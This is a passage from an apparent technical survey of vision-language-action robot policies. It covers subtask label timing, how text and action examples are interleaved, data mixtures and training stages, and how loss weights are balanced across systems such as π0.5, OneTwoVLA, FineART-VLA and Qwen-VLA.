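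Suppose that an operator takes ten seconds to pick up a plate and then carries it to the sink, and that the recording runs at 50 frames per second. The label "pick up the plate" should cover 500 frames. If the annotator ends it half a second late, it covers another

$$0.5\ \text{s} \times 50\ \text{frames/s} = 25\ \text{frames}$$

in which the arm is already moving towards the sink. These frames equal 5 percent of the segment's true length. In a segment of 5.5 seconds, the AIRoA-0 average, the same delay would equal 9 percent.

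Action chunks increase the number of affected frames. A π0.5 chunk holds 50 commands, so even with a perfect boundary, the last 49 frames of "pick up the plate" have chunks that run into the next step. The late boundary adds 25 frames whose chunks contain only carrying. In total, 74 frames pair "pick up the plate" with some or all of the next movement, unless the training code cuts chunks off at the boundary.

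These errors occur at the boundaries between subtasks, where the policy should rely most on the subtask text. Halfway through a grasp, the camera image usually shows what will happen next. Once the plate is in the gripper, however, it could go into the sink or onto a rack, and the subtask text specifies which. If many boundaries are labelled late, the training examples repeatedly show the motion changing before the text does, and the network can lower its loss by starting the next step without waiting for new text.

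An early boundary instead pairs "put the plate in the sink" with the end of the grasp, so the policy may learn to finish grasping under that instruction. This could even help when the planner switches to the next subtask too soon.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota try to limit the noise by using coarse subtasks and giving the labelling model images from the whole trajectory. They do not measure how much harm the noise does. A developer could measure this by shifting every boundary by a known amount, retraining, and comparing how well the robot responds when the subtask changes. A developer could also pair the frames near a boundary with the overall instruction instead of a subtask, so that doubtful labels do not affect the action loss.

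### Two meanings of interleaving

Papers use "interleaving" for two arrangements of text and actions. In one, a training batch mixes separate text examples and action examples. In the other, a single example contains both, with the subtask first and the actions after it. For one frame of the plate recording, the two arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | Input | Output to learn |
|---|---|---|
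| Mixed batch, text example | Images, "put away the dishes" | "pick up the plate" |
| Mixed batch, action example | Images, "pick up the plate" | Action chunk |
| Single sequence | Images, "put away the dishes" | "pick up the plate", then the action chunk |

Hancock and colleagues use separate examples to train the network to name subtasks and to output movements. In the movement examples, the network receives an image and a subtask such as "grasp the yellow pepper" and learns to output the movements as ordinary numbers in text. Wang and colleagues also turn their labels into separate questions about images. The six types of question differ in when the question is asked, what the answer contains and how much of the subtask history the network receives.

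With mixed batches, a developer can change the number of text examples without changing the number of action examples. The text can also come from recordings that have no usable actions. Single sequences supply a subtask with every chunk and match run time, when the network writes text and then acts on it, but they repeat the same text target on hundreds of nearly identical frames. In both arrangements, the action part normally trains on the labelled subtask rather than one the network generated.

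### How OneTwoVLA decides when to write

OneTwoVLA, from Tsinghua University and partners, extends the single sequence with a choice: at each step the network either writes new text or acts on the text it already has. It starts from π0 and has two added tokens, one that begins reasoning and one that begins acting. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Store the first camera images as reference images, and start with no reasoning text.
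2. Give the network the current images, the reference images, the instruction and the latest text. It outputs one of the two tokens.
3. If it outputs the reasoning token, it writes new text, which replaces the old. The current images become the new reference images.
4. If it outputs the acting token, it also takes in the robot's joint readings and produces an action chunk, which the robot carries out.
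5. Return to step 2, and stop when the text states that the task is finished.

The text is longer than a π0.5 subtask. It describes the scene, lists the plan, summarises completed steps and names the next one, for example "put the beef into the hotpot strainer". The reference images show the scene when the network generated the text. Without them, a description such as "the bottle is to the left of the gripper" would become confusing as soon as the gripper moved.

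Training the network to choose between reasoning and acting is hard because most frames call for action. A network that nearly always outputs the acting token gets a low loss but rarely updates its text. To counter this, Lin and colleagues can add examples from acting periods that pair the current images with outdated text, with the reasoning token as the correct output.

Having the network write text only at key moments saves a lot of time. On a desktop graphics card, the network took about 0.1 seconds to produce actions, 0.85 seconds to write 20 tokens and 4.4 seconds to write 200. In one cooking trial that lasted 183 seconds, it wrote text five times, which took 16 seconds in total. The robot still has to stop for two or three seconds when the text is long.

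On three long tasks with 20 trials each, OneTwoVLA succeeded 87 percent of the time on average. Lin and colleagues report leads of 30 percent over π0 and 24 percent over a two-model system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the subtasks. But they did not test OneTwoVLA without the reference images or without the decision tokens, so the experiments don't show how much either contributes. OneTwoVLA also receives joint readings from two earlier moments, which the original π0 does not, and Gemini's slow responses hurt the two-model system.

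The paper's main ablation tests the effect of adding 16,000 synthetic images with instructions and reasoning to the training data. The robot had to pick up an object that a person named or described. With the extra data, success rose from 78 to 88 percent in a familiar setting, and from 8 to 73 percent in new settings, where many of the objects were missing from the robot data. Both versions write text before acting, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of interleaving.

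### What the action part receives

A developer also has to decide whether the action part receives only the current subtask or the overall instruction as well.

If it receives both, the instruction gives it a way around the subtask. The earlier limit on what a policy can gain from language then becomes tighter:

$$I(\hat\ell;a\mid o,\ell)\;\le\;H(\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)\;\le\;H(\hat\ell\mid o)$$

The subtask can add only information that the policy cannot already infer from the instruction $\ell$ and the observation $o$. If the instruction is "put the plate in the sink" and the plate is on the counter, the first subtask is obvious, so its text adds nothing. If the instruction is "put away the dishes", the subtask still specifies whether the plate or the cup comes first. The risk that the policy bypasses the subtask is therefore greatest when instructions are specific.

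If the action part receives only the subtask, it has no such route, but it also cannot detect a wrong subtask. When the planner writes "pick up the cup" and the person asked for the plate, the action part has no other text from which to correct the mistake.

The three systems make different choices:

| System | Words available to the action part | Source of the subtask at run time |
|---|---|---|
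| π0.5 | Subtask only | Text from the same network |
| OneTwoVLA | Instruction and latest reasoning text | Text from the same network |
| AIRoA-0, first training stage | Either the instruction or a subtask | Supplied from outside, if used |
| AIRoA-0, second training stage | Instruction and predicted stage of the task | A classifier that reads the backbone's features |

In the first training stage, AIRoA-0 gets the task instruction in some examples and the subtask in others, so it learns to act on either. In the examples with the instruction, the backbone also learns to write the subtask, but the action expert never receives that text. The second training stage adds a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of task stages, each covering several subtasks. For example, a parts-sorting job with eight subtasks has three task stages. The action expert receives the chosen task stage as text.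 Wu, Ota and colleagues do not test these design choices separately, so the system's 78 percent average success on ten tasks is not evidence for any one of them.

Keeping the instruction out of the action part takes more care than you would expect from the π0.5 equations. Black and colleagues write the training loss with the instruction, $\ell$, as the text input to the action expert, though the symbol may stand for whatever text the network receives.

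If the instruction and subtask share a single sequence, the actions can depend on more of the instruction than the subtask states, even when the instruction's tokens are hidden from the action expert. The subtask tokens carry information from the instruction, picked up through attention, and the image tokens may too. Preventing this requires a second pass in which the subtask replaces the instruction. A developer can then change the instruction while holding the subtask, images and noise fixed, and check that the predicted actions stay the same.

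Wu, Matsushima and Ota tested the choice in a system with a separate planner and a π0.5-based executor. They used two suites from LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects, positions, wording and tasks of LIBERO. They also varied a visual gate, a small network that reduces the weight of image regions that the current step does not need. Average success was:

| Words given to the executor | Goal suite, no gate (%) | Goal suite, gate (%) | Object suite, no gate (%) | Object suite, gate (%) |
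|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 57.8 | 62.5 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Detailed subtask only | 37.8 | 35.0 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Both | 37.9 | 70.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 |

They conclude that adding the subtask to the instruction works better than replacing the instruction with it. With the gate, the results support this strongly on the Goal suite but only slightly on the Object suite. Without the gate, using both was no better than using the subtask alone on Goal and was 8 points worse on Object, so the conclusion may not transfer to a policy without a gate, such as π0.5. The comparison also uses task success rates, and a policy could succeed by following the instruction while ignoring the subtask.

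The action part can still depend heavily on a bad subtask even if it also receives the original instruction. Wu, Matsushima and Ota report that their executor, which receives both, typically follows a wrong subtask instead of recovering. In OneTwoVLA, when the text gave the wrong location for a food item, the robot reached for that location. Neither paper gives a rate for this behaviour.

### From labelled subtasks to predicted ones

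In training, the action part gets subtasks from people or a labelling model, but on the robot it gets subtasks that a network has predicted. The predicted subtasks can be wrong, early, late or worded in an unfamiliar way. They can also appear in situations where they never appeared in the demonstrations, such as "put the plate in the sink" when the gripper is empty, so imitation learning gives the policy no example of what to do.

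Differences in wording are the easiest to reduce. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* trains on several phrasings of each label. Wu, Matsushima and Ota have the planner write in the same form as the training labels, which lets them use either of two planners with one executor. AIRoA-0's classifier avoids the problem because it can only choose a stage from its list.

Timing errors need other methods. Lin and colleagues train OneTwoVLA to produce the operator's actions from outdated text while it should be writing an update, so that a late update does not cause erratic movement. This deliberately pairs outdated text with the operator's current actions, as a late subtask boundary would. It should make the robot steadier, but it may also weaken the text's effect on motion around transitions.

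AIRoA-0 smooths its stage predictions with a moving average. If the newest prediction had a weight of 0.2, a single confident error would leave the correct stage with 80 percent of the probability, and the text would not change. A real transition would take four predictions to register, because the old stage would still have $0.8^3 = 0.51$ of the probability after three and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ after four. At five predictions per second, the delay would be 0.8 seconds. Smoothing therefore suppresses brief errors but delays updates, and it does not correct persistent errors.

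Hancock and colleagues instead check the result of each action chunk. Their policy generates all its subtasks from the first image, and after each chunk Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether to repeat the current subtask or move to the next. They also trained their own network on examples of completed and incomplete subtasks, but it did not check subtasks reliably. Because the list of subtasks is fixed, the checker can correct when the policy moves to the next subtask, but it can't fix a bad plan.

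Recovery demonstrations cover situations that ordinary recordings leave out. Lin and colleagues collected 300 of them for two tasks, with text containing a description of the error and an instruction to try again. OneTwoVLA recovered from 8 of 10 errors, compared with 8 of 14 for π0 and 7 of 12 for the two-model system. With so few errors, the differences could be due to chance.

Training the action part on the network's own predicted subtasks is risky with ordinary demonstrations, because the prediction can differ from what the operator did. If the operator picked up the plate and the network predicts "pick up the cup", the training example pairs the cup's name with a movement towards the plate. Enough examples like this would train the policy to ignore the subtask. A predicted phrase is safe to use when it describes the recorded movement in different words, such as "grab the plate". When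 it names another step, the example also needs a movement that carries out that step.

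## Mixing the data and ordering the training stages

Labelled demonstrations of the target job are usually a small part of the data used to train a VLA. The rest may include recordings of other robots, captioned photographs and questions about images. A developer has to decide how often each source should appear in a batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights, and whether to keep every source throughout training. Black and colleagues describe both choices for π0.5, and they retrained the model without some of its sources to see which ones were necessary.

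### The data behind π0.5

| Source | Contents | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots in homes | About 400 hours of household tasks in about 100 homes | Action tokens, flow matching |
| Fixed arms in homes | One or two arms mounted in a wider range of homes | Action tokens, flow matching |
| Laboratory robots | Tasks such as folding shirts, on many types of robot, plus the public Open X-Embodiment collection | Action tokens |
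| Subtask labels | Phrases and object boxes added to the three sources above | Text |
| Web data | Captions, questions about images, and object locations | Text |
| Spoken subtasks | Commands that an expert gave to a running policy | Text |

An example can contribute to a loss only if it contains the target that loss requires. A captioned photograph has no motor commands, so it affects the action expert only through the backbone's features. A labelled robot recording has targets for text prediction, action-token prediction and flow matching. The team could also have used the laboratory recordings for flow matching, but dropped them before adding the action expert.

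In the first training stage, only 2.4 percent of these examples came from mobile robots doing household tasks, which is the policy's final job. A random batch of 64 would contain about 1.5 of them on average (64 × 0.024). The paper does not give the sampling ratio for each source or the share of subtask text in the whole mixture.

Data from robots with different numbers of joints needs a common format before it can go in the same batch. π0.5 pads shorter action vectors with zeros and adds a note to the prompt indicating whether the commands set joint angles or the gripper's position. Padding can distort the mixture, as Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LabVLA*, a policy for scientific laboratories. Their vectors had 32 numbers, of which a single-armed robot typically used eight. Early versions averaged the error over all 32, which cut that robot's loss to a quarter of its proper size.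 By the same arithmetic, a two-armed robot with 16 active numbers would have had twice the influence of a single-armed one, whatever the sampling ratio. Averaging over only the active numbers fixed the problem, but the team then had to retune the learning rate.

### Two stages of training

π0.5's first stage ran for 280,000 steps. Every output was a discrete token, whether it stood for a word, an object's position or a movement, so the backbone needed only a next-token loss. Black and colleagues then attached the action expert and trained for another 80,000 steps on the next-token and flow-matching losses together.

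They changed the data at the same point:

- They dropped the laboratory recordings, to focus the model on mobile robots and varied homes.
- They kept only the successful episodes from the home recordings, and only those below a length limit.
- They kept the web data, to preserve what the backbone knew about images and language.
- They kept the subtask labels for the home recordings.
- They added the spoken subtasks.

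This order puts the broadest data first and the cleanest data last. A failed grasp can still help the backbone learn to recognize a plate, but it is a poor example for the expert that will control the robot. The schedule works, but the changes all came at once, and the paper reports no run with a different split of steps, with laboratory data kept to the end, or with spoken subtasks from the start. These experiments therefore don't show whether another schedule would work better.

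Another experiment does show how much the other sources contribute before the model specialises. Black and colleagues first trained the model on actions from non-mobile robots, then for 40,000 steps on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Each version used the same number of distinct examples, so only the variety of homes changed. Scores on household tasks generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes.

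Two further models were trained only on mobile-robot data. Both did significantly worse. One of them was trained on data from the test homes, but this did not make up for the missing variety of the other sources.

### Removing web data or other robots

The team trained four reduced versions of π0.5 to test individual data sources. Each did the same household tasks as in the comparison of subtask sources, again with 40 trials in total. The team compared scores with a two-sided t-test.

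A second test measured whether the robot followed a specific instruction, such as "put the scissors in the drawer". In two unfamiliar kitchens, the robot had five objects in front of it, so a policy that ignored the instruction should choose correctly only about 20 percent of the time. The target was always further away than the other objects, so a policy that reached for the nearest one would fail. Some objects were new examples of familiar categories, including tongs, bowls and cutting boards. The unfamiliar categories were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles. The description of this test does not state the number of trials.

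| Data removed | Household tasks | Instructions, familiar objects | Instructions, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | No significant difference | No significant loss reported | Significantly worse |
| Fixed arms in homes | Significantly worse | Worse | Worse |
| Laboratory robots | Significantly worse | Worse | Worse |
| Both sets of other robots | Worse than removing either | Worse | Worse |

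Recordings from other robots mattered in every test, even though those robots had different bodies and often did different jobs. Web data had a narrower effect. Black and colleagues suggest that it teaches the model about objects that never appear in robot recordings. This fits both the result on unfamiliar objects and the results by task, where removing web data again hurt performance on the drawer task but had little effect on the dishes.

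Web data may have affected performance on household tasks even though the difference was not significant. If scores vary by about 25 points between trials, as assumed earlier, two averages of 40 trials must differ by about 11 points to reach significance at the usual 5 percent level. The test would usually miss a real loss of five points.

In the comparison of subtask sources, scores fell significantly when a version trained without web data chose the subtasks and the full π0.5 carried them out. Surprisingly, scores did not fall significantly when the version without web data did both jobs. Perhaps a planner works best with the executor it trained alongside. The difference could also be due to chance, with one comparison just above the significance threshold and the other just below it.

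Black and colleagues also compared π0.5 with a model trained on the same robot data with the same two-stage recipe, but without web data or subtask labels. π0.5 did significantly better on household tasks but followed instructions only slightly more often. The original π0, which trained without action tokens, followed instructions much less often than either. So training on action tokens probably accounts for a large part of π0.5's advantage over π0 in following instructions, and the web data and subtask labels for much less.

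### How often each kind of example appears

A sampling ratio sets the chance that an example in a batch comes from a given source. Suppose that 5 percent of examples have subtask text to predict and that the training program fills each batch of 64 at random. The probability that a batch contains no subtask text is

$$(1-0.05)^{64} \approx 0.038$$

or about 4 percent. Over 300,000 steps, that is more than 11,000 updates in which the network gets no practice at naming subtasks. These gaps do little harm by themselves, because an optimiser averages over many steps. The larger difficulty is that an average batch has only 3.2 text examples, so the text gradient is noisy. Reserving three slots in every batch would prevent empty batches while keeping the share close to 5 percent, but the gradient would still depend on very few examples.

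The developer could instead raise the share to 30 percent, which gives 19.2 text examples per batch. The number of other examples then falls 26 percent, from 60.8 to 44.8. If those are the action examples, training needs 36 percent more steps to cover as many of them as before.

Oversampling also repeats the text examples. With a pool of a million, 300,000 training steps would use each one about once if text made up 5 percent of the mix, and nearly six times if it made up 30 percent. With that much repetition, the network could memorise the phrase that goes with each picture. The pool is also less varied than its size suggests, because neighbouring frames share a label.

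This arithmetic applies when text and action examples are separate. When a single sequence contains both, as in OneTwoVLA, the developer has to adjust the weight of the text loss instead.

#### Balancing large and small tasks

The same trade-off arises between tasks. Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, describe a dataset of 151 two-armed tasks, some with a few dozen episodes and others with tens of thousands. They choose a task first and then a random frame from it. The probability of choosing task $i$, which has $n_i$ usable frames, is

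$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a sampling exponent, unrelated to the loss weight with the same symbol. Setting $\alpha=1$ makes every frame equally likely, so large tasks dominate, while $\alpha=0$ makes every task equally likely regardless of its size.

If one task has a million frames and another has 10,000, the small task gets 1 percent of the draws at $\alpha=1$ and 50 percent at $\alpha=0$. At $\alpha=0.5$, it gets 9 percent, and each of its frames is drawn ten times as often as a frame from the large task. Choghari and colleagues used 0.5 in every run, so their results do not show whether it is the best value.

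### Mixtures in three systems from 2026

| System | Published shares | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VLA | 8.5% vision-language data and 91.5% movement data, with a figure for each source | Words to actions, mixed data, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| FineART-VLA | 30% subtask text and 70% actions | 300,000 further steps from the public π0.5 weights |
| LabVLA | None | 100,000 steps on text and action tokens, then 80,000 with an action expert |

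*Qwen-VLA* (Wang, Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a data mixture. The Qwen team's model has a four-billion-parameter backbone and controls both robot arms and navigating robots. Manipulation recordings make up 74.2 percent of the main training stage, navigation 7.5 percent, people's hand movements filmed from their own viewpoint 6.0 percent, and the team's own simulated demonstrations 3.7 percent. The vision-language data consist of general images and text (3.4 percent), object locations (2.5 percent), questions about driving scenes (2.4 percent) and detailed captions of robot actions (0.2 percent). The paper lists these figures as sampling weights but elsewhere calls the 3.4 percent a share of tokens. Sampling weights and token shares can differ a lot, since a long caption has many more tokens than a short answer.

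Qwen-VLA's action captions are the closest match to subtask labels. The roughly 48,000 captions split coarse instructions into steps such as picking up a bowl from its far right edge, rotating it twice and setting it down. They make up only 0.2 percent of the mix, so 88 percent of random batches of 64 would contain none. That may be enough for Qwen-VLA, which does not write a subtask before each movement, but copying that share would be risky for a policy that does. Qwen-VLA's simulated demonstrations are also cut into subtask segments, so the action decoder trains on short instructions as well as long ones.

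FineART-VLA is much closer to π0.5 in purpose, because it predicts a subtask and then acts on it. It learned from 533,913 labelled subtasks in 1,718 hours of recordings. In each batch of 64, 30 percent of examples train the network to name the subtask, and the other 70 percent train it to move, given the correct subtask. The full run uses 19.2 million examples, and about 5.8 million of them train it to name subtasks. Those 5.8 million provide roughly 11 frames for each labelled subtask, so the network trains on most labels more than once even though the run covers only about a tenth of all the frames.

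Ren and colleagues' LabVLA follows π0.5's training order most closely. Its backbone first learns to answer questions about images and to predict subtasks and action tokens, using four data collections. The backbone then trains together with an action expert on one of those collections and on simulated laboratory work. Ren and colleagues name the four collections but don't report how often they sample each one, so another team could copy the schedule but would have to guess the proportions.

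Step counts are also hard to compare between systems because batch sizes differ. LabVLA's first stage has a third as many steps as FineART-VLA's run, but with 1,536 examples per batch, it processes about 154 million examples, eight times as many.

The shares measure different things, because FineART-VLA's 30 percent covers only subtask text and Qwen-VLA's 8.5 percent covers mostly text about other subjects. FineART-VLA also started from weights that had already been through π0.5's training, so 30 percent would need testing on a policy that starts from an ordinary VLM.

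### Experiments that vary the mixture

Choghari and colleagues trained four models, with and without subtask text and with and without a stop-gradient between the action expert and the backbone. They ran each model 25 times on each of six real tasks, for 150 trials per model. Subtask training raised average success from 26.0 to 28.0 percent with the stop-gradient, and from 17.3 to 24.7 percent without the stop-gradient. The standard error of each difference is about five points, so either gain could be due to chance.

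Subtask training also had opposite effects on different tasks, which the averages don't show. With the stop-gradient, it lowered success at putting a cup on a shelf from 96 to 72 percent, but raised success at folding a towel from 16 to 32 percent. The shelf task has a single step, so naming subtasks plausibly adds little there.

Two other tests, both without the stop-gradient, showed much larger differences. In one, the robot had to put a doughnut into the left, middle or right bin. The model with subtask training succeeded in all 25 trials. The model without it succeeded in 8 and chose the wrong bin in the rest. In the other test, the robot had to prepare breakfast, and neither model ever completed the task on its own. When a person supplied each subtask, the model with subtask training succeeded 76 percent of the time and the other model 16 percent.

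These results support training on subtasks, but they say little about how much subtask text to include. Turning it off changed three things together:

- The network no longer learned to write subtasks.
- The action part received the name of the whole task instead of the current subtask.
- Every example in the batch trained actions, which raised the total from 13.4 million to 19.2 million.

The breakfast result may be due more to the second change than to the first, because one model was trained to act on subtasks, while the other was trained only on whole-task names and then had to act on short commands.

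The variety of robot tasks mattered too. When Choghari and colleagues kept only picking, placing and sorting tasks, which account for 71 percent of the frames, average success fell from 24.7 to 14.0 percent over 150 trials each. That gap is more than twice its standard error. Training length stayed the same, so the model did worse overall even though it practiced the remaining tasks more. Ren and colleagues saw a similar effect in LabVLA, where larger and more varied data in the second stage raised success at moving a beaker from 60 to 86 percent over 120 episodes. Their comparison changed both the amount and the variety of data, so it does not separate their effects.

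*Qwen-VLA* compares a model trained only on movement data with one also trained on general images and text. Their success rates were nearly the same on LIBERO and on Simpler-WidowX, a simulated test with one arm. Adding images and text raised success from 51.1 to 56.0 percent on a humanoid version of RoboCasa and from 81.8 to 86.4 percent on RoboTwin, a set of two-armed tasks. These two tests have more varied objects and instructions, so the gains resemble those of π0.5, which web data helped with unfamiliar objects. *Qwen-VLA* does not state what share of the training data in this experiment was images and text.

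*Qwen-VLA* also includes a real sweep of a sampling ratio, though not one for subtask text. Before the model sees any images, its action decoder learns to produce movements from words alone. The team varied how much of the data in this stage was synthetic and measured success on Simpler-WidowX after fine-tuning:

| Data for the words-to-actions stage | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Stage skipped | 60.9 |
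| Real data only | 51.0 |
| 10% synthetic, 90% real | 65.4 |
| About 20% synthetic, 80% real | 71.1 |
| Synthetic data only | 64.1 |

Training on real data alone was worse than skipping the stage, while a mix that was one-fifth synthetic gave the best result. Testing only the two pure datasets would have shown a gain of about three points at best and missed most of the benefit. Comparing training with and without subtask text could likewise miss the best share of it. Success also fell from 71.1 percent when the stage ran for 2,000 steps to 60.4 percent when it ran for 40,000.

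None of these four systems has a published test comparing several shares of subtask text. For π0.5, Black and colleagues removed whole data sources. FineART-VLA was tested only with its 30 percent share or without it. Qwen-VLA's 0.2 percent share of action captions was not tested separately, and LabVLA's ratios were neither published nor tested.

One likely reason is computing time, since each FineART-VLA run took about a week on eight H100 GPUs. A fair sweep should also keep the number of action examples constant, because otherwise a run with a larger share of text would train on fewer of them. To match the 13.4 million action examples in the original run, a version with 10 percent text would need about 233,000 steps and one with 50 percent would need 420,000. Together, those two runs would take a little over two weeks on the same hardware.

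The robot trials could take longer than the training. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 25 to 35 percent requires about 325 trials per model, more than twice as many as Choghari and colleagues ran. A test like the doughnut task, where subtask training had a very large effect, would need far fewer, so it is a more practical place to start comparing shares.

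## Setting the loss weights and measuring gradient conflict

Sampling ratios control how often a network trains on each kind of output, and loss weights control how much each example of that output contributes to the loss. The two can partly substitute for each other. If a developer halves the share of subtask text and doubles its weight, the text gradient stays the same on average but varies more between batches, because each batch contains fewer text examples.

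Written out for one example with both text and actions, the combined loss is

$$L \;=\; \underbrace{-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)}_{\text{cross-entropy on tokens}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{HD}\big\| v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,c)-(A-\epsilon)\big\|^2}_{\text{flow-matching error}}$$

The cross-entropy term is the usual next-token loss, averaged over $M$ tokens $x_i$ that include both subtask words and action tokens. The flow-matching term is averaged over $H$ commands with $D$ numbers each.

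Black and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 in the first stage of π0.5's training and to 10 in the second. They report that this order kept pretraining stable and produced a model that followed language very well. Gradients from text and actions can conflict even when $\alpha=0$, because the cross-entropy term also covers action tokens.

### Why α is not the action loss's share

The share of the total loss that comes from actions depends on the size of both losses as well as on $\alpha$, so $\alpha=10$ does not mean that actions count ten times as much as text. Suppose that the average cross-entropy per token is 1.5 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) and the average squared error is 0.05. The weighted terms are then 1.5 and 0.5, so flow matching makes up a quarter of the total loss. If the squared error halves during training and the text loss stays the same, flow matching's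 share falls to about 14 percent with the same $\alpha$.

The size of the squared error also depends on the units. A one-centimetre error gives a squared error of 1 in centimetres and 0.0001 in metres. π0.5 removes most of this problem by rescaling every action dimension to roughly the same range. *Concertina* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter. The model of the same name generates actions inside the VLM, without an action expert. Its position changes are in metres and vary far less, numerically, than its rotation and gripper values. With equal weights on all three, the model completed an average of 0.41 tasks on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives the robot five instructions in a row. With weights of 500 for position, 10 for rotation and 1 for the gripper, it completed 1.84. Each figure comes from 1,000 sequences, and the two versions differed only in these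 weights.

Summing and averaging the squared errors also give very different losses. A π0.5 chunk has at least 900 numbers, so the sum is at least 900 times the average. With 900 numbers, an $\alpha$ of 10 on the average has the same effect as an $\alpha$ of about 0.011 on the sum. The equation in the π0.5 paper has a plain squared norm, which taken literally is a sum, so anyone who copies the 10 should check whether their own code sums or averages.

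Masking also changes the effective weight. If 30 percent of the examples in a batch have no actions, dividing the total flow-matching error by the batch size turns an $\alpha$ of 10 into 7, while dividing by the number of examples with actions keeps it at 10. Padded action dimensions cause the same kind of problem, as Ren and colleagues found with LabVLA.

Concertina learns by hiding some of the commands in a demonstration and predicting them. The share of hidden commands varies at random, so the loss has to be corrected in every batch. Wang and colleagues do this by dividing each command's loss by the probability of hiding it. A command with a 20 percent chance of being hidden has its loss multiplied by five when it is hidden. On CALVIN, this correction raised the average number of tasks completed from 1.33 to 1.70.

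An optimiser updates the model's weights using gradients, so the size of the gradients matters more than the size of the losses. Most VLAs train with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Multiplying a loss by ten therefore has almost no effect on weights that receive no other loss. This applies to the action expert, because only the flow-matching error reaches it. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 mostly affects the backbone, which receives gradients from both flow matching and the token loss. A stop-gradient keeps the flow-matching gradients out of the backbone, so an insulated policy can use $\alpha=1$.

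### Six words against sixty action tokens

The cross-entropy term has a weighting problem of its own, which $\alpha$ cannot fix. Take the subtask "put the plate in the sink", and count each of its six words as one token. With FAST, a one-second chunk for a two-armed robot adds about 60 action tokens. In a single average over all 66 tokens, the subtask has

$$\frac{6}{6+60} \approx 9\%$$

of the weight. Its share of the loss can be smaller still. If the subtask words cost 0.2 nats each and the action tokens 2 nats each, the words contribute 1 percent of the total. Their loss could double and the combined average would rise only from 1.84 to 1.85, a change that nobody would notice on a training curve.

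Most of those six words are also easy to predict. After "put the plate in", for example, the next word is almost certainly "the". One word, "plate" or "cup", mostly determines which subtask the network predicts, and it has about 1.5 percent of the weight.

Even when text and actions are in separate examples, the weight on text depends on how the program averages the loss. Suppose a batch of 64 has 19 text examples of six tokens each and 45 action examples of 60 tokens each. If the program averages within each example first, text gets about 30 percent of the weight, matching its share of the examples. If it pools all the tokens in the batch, text accounts for 114 of 2,814 tokens, or about 4 percent. Two teams could therefore report the same data mixture while one gives text more than seven times as much weight as the other.

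A simple remedy is to average each kind of token separately:

$$L = w_{\text{sub}}\,L_{\text{subtask}} + w_{\text{tok}}\,L_{\text{action tokens}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{flow}}$$

With both $w$ values at 1, the six-word subtask has as much total weight as the action tokens, so each word counts ten times as much as one action token. This might be too much if the network starts to memorise the labels, but the developer can now see this and lower the subtask's $w$. Even a team that keeps the single average should log the three losses separately.

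### Published weights

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, train a backbone to predict action tokens while an action expert learns flow matching, much as in π0.5. At run time, their method, TokenPB, draws 16 action chunks from the expert and executes the one that the backbone considers most probable. They put the weight on the token loss instead of the flow-matching loss:

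$$L = L_{\text{flow}} + \beta\,L_{\text{tokens}}$$

Dividing by $\beta$ shows that this has the same balance as $\alpha = 1/\beta$. Their usual value, $\beta=3$, corresponds to $\alpha\approx0.33$, one thirtieth of the value for π0.5. They also divide the token loss by the number of tokens in each chunk, so movements with longer encodings don't count more.

*3DThinkVLA* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines robot data with questions about the positions and distances of objects in photographs. It gives the action loss a weight of 1 and the text loss a weight of 0.1. π0.5 uses the same ratio, but the match means little because the action loss in *3DThinkVLA* is the absolute error of the commands rather than a flow-matching error.

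| System | Token loss | Action loss | Action weight ÷ token weight | Other values tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, first stage | Text and action tokens | None | 0 | None in the main experiments |
| π0.5, second stage | Text and action tokens | Flow matching | 10 | None in the main experiments |
| TokenPB on LIBERO | Action tokens | Flow matching | 0.33 | Four values |
| 3DThinkVLA | Answers about images | Absolute error | 10 | None reported |

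Only TokenPB's weight comes with a sweep. Zhao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter backbone on LIBERO with four values of $\beta$, and once without the token loss:

| $\beta$ | Equivalent $\alpha$ | Success (%) | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flow matching only) | – | 91.9 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 95.4 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 96.8 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 96.2 | +0.24 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 94.7 | +0.19 |

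An intermediate value works best. With LIBERO's usual 2,000 trials, the standard error of a difference is about 0.6 points, so the difference between 3 and 20 is quite clear, but the one between 3 and 5 could be noise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that at 20 the backbone specialises in telling action tokens apart, which makes movement less smooth.

The gain over flow matching alone is smaller than the table suggests. The 96.8 percent matches the paper's result elsewhere for choosing among 16 chunks, and the 91.9 percent matches its result for a single chunk. When the model trained on both losses produced a single chunk, it succeeded 93.2 percent of the time in one table and 93.9 percent in another. Training on tokens therefore accounts for one or two points, and selection at run time for most of the rest. The sweep may largely show which $\beta$ makes the backbone good at evaluating actions,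 and π0.5 does not use its backbone for that.

The sweep also stops well short of π0.5's setting of $\alpha=10$, which would correspond to $\beta=0.1$. It includes no subtask text, so it cannot show how much loss weight that text needs.

### Gradient cosine similarity

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the text loss on the backbone's weights, and $g_a$ the gradient of the action loss on the same weights. Their cosine similarity is

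$$\cos(g_t,g_a)=\frac{g_t\cdot g_a}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_a\|}$$

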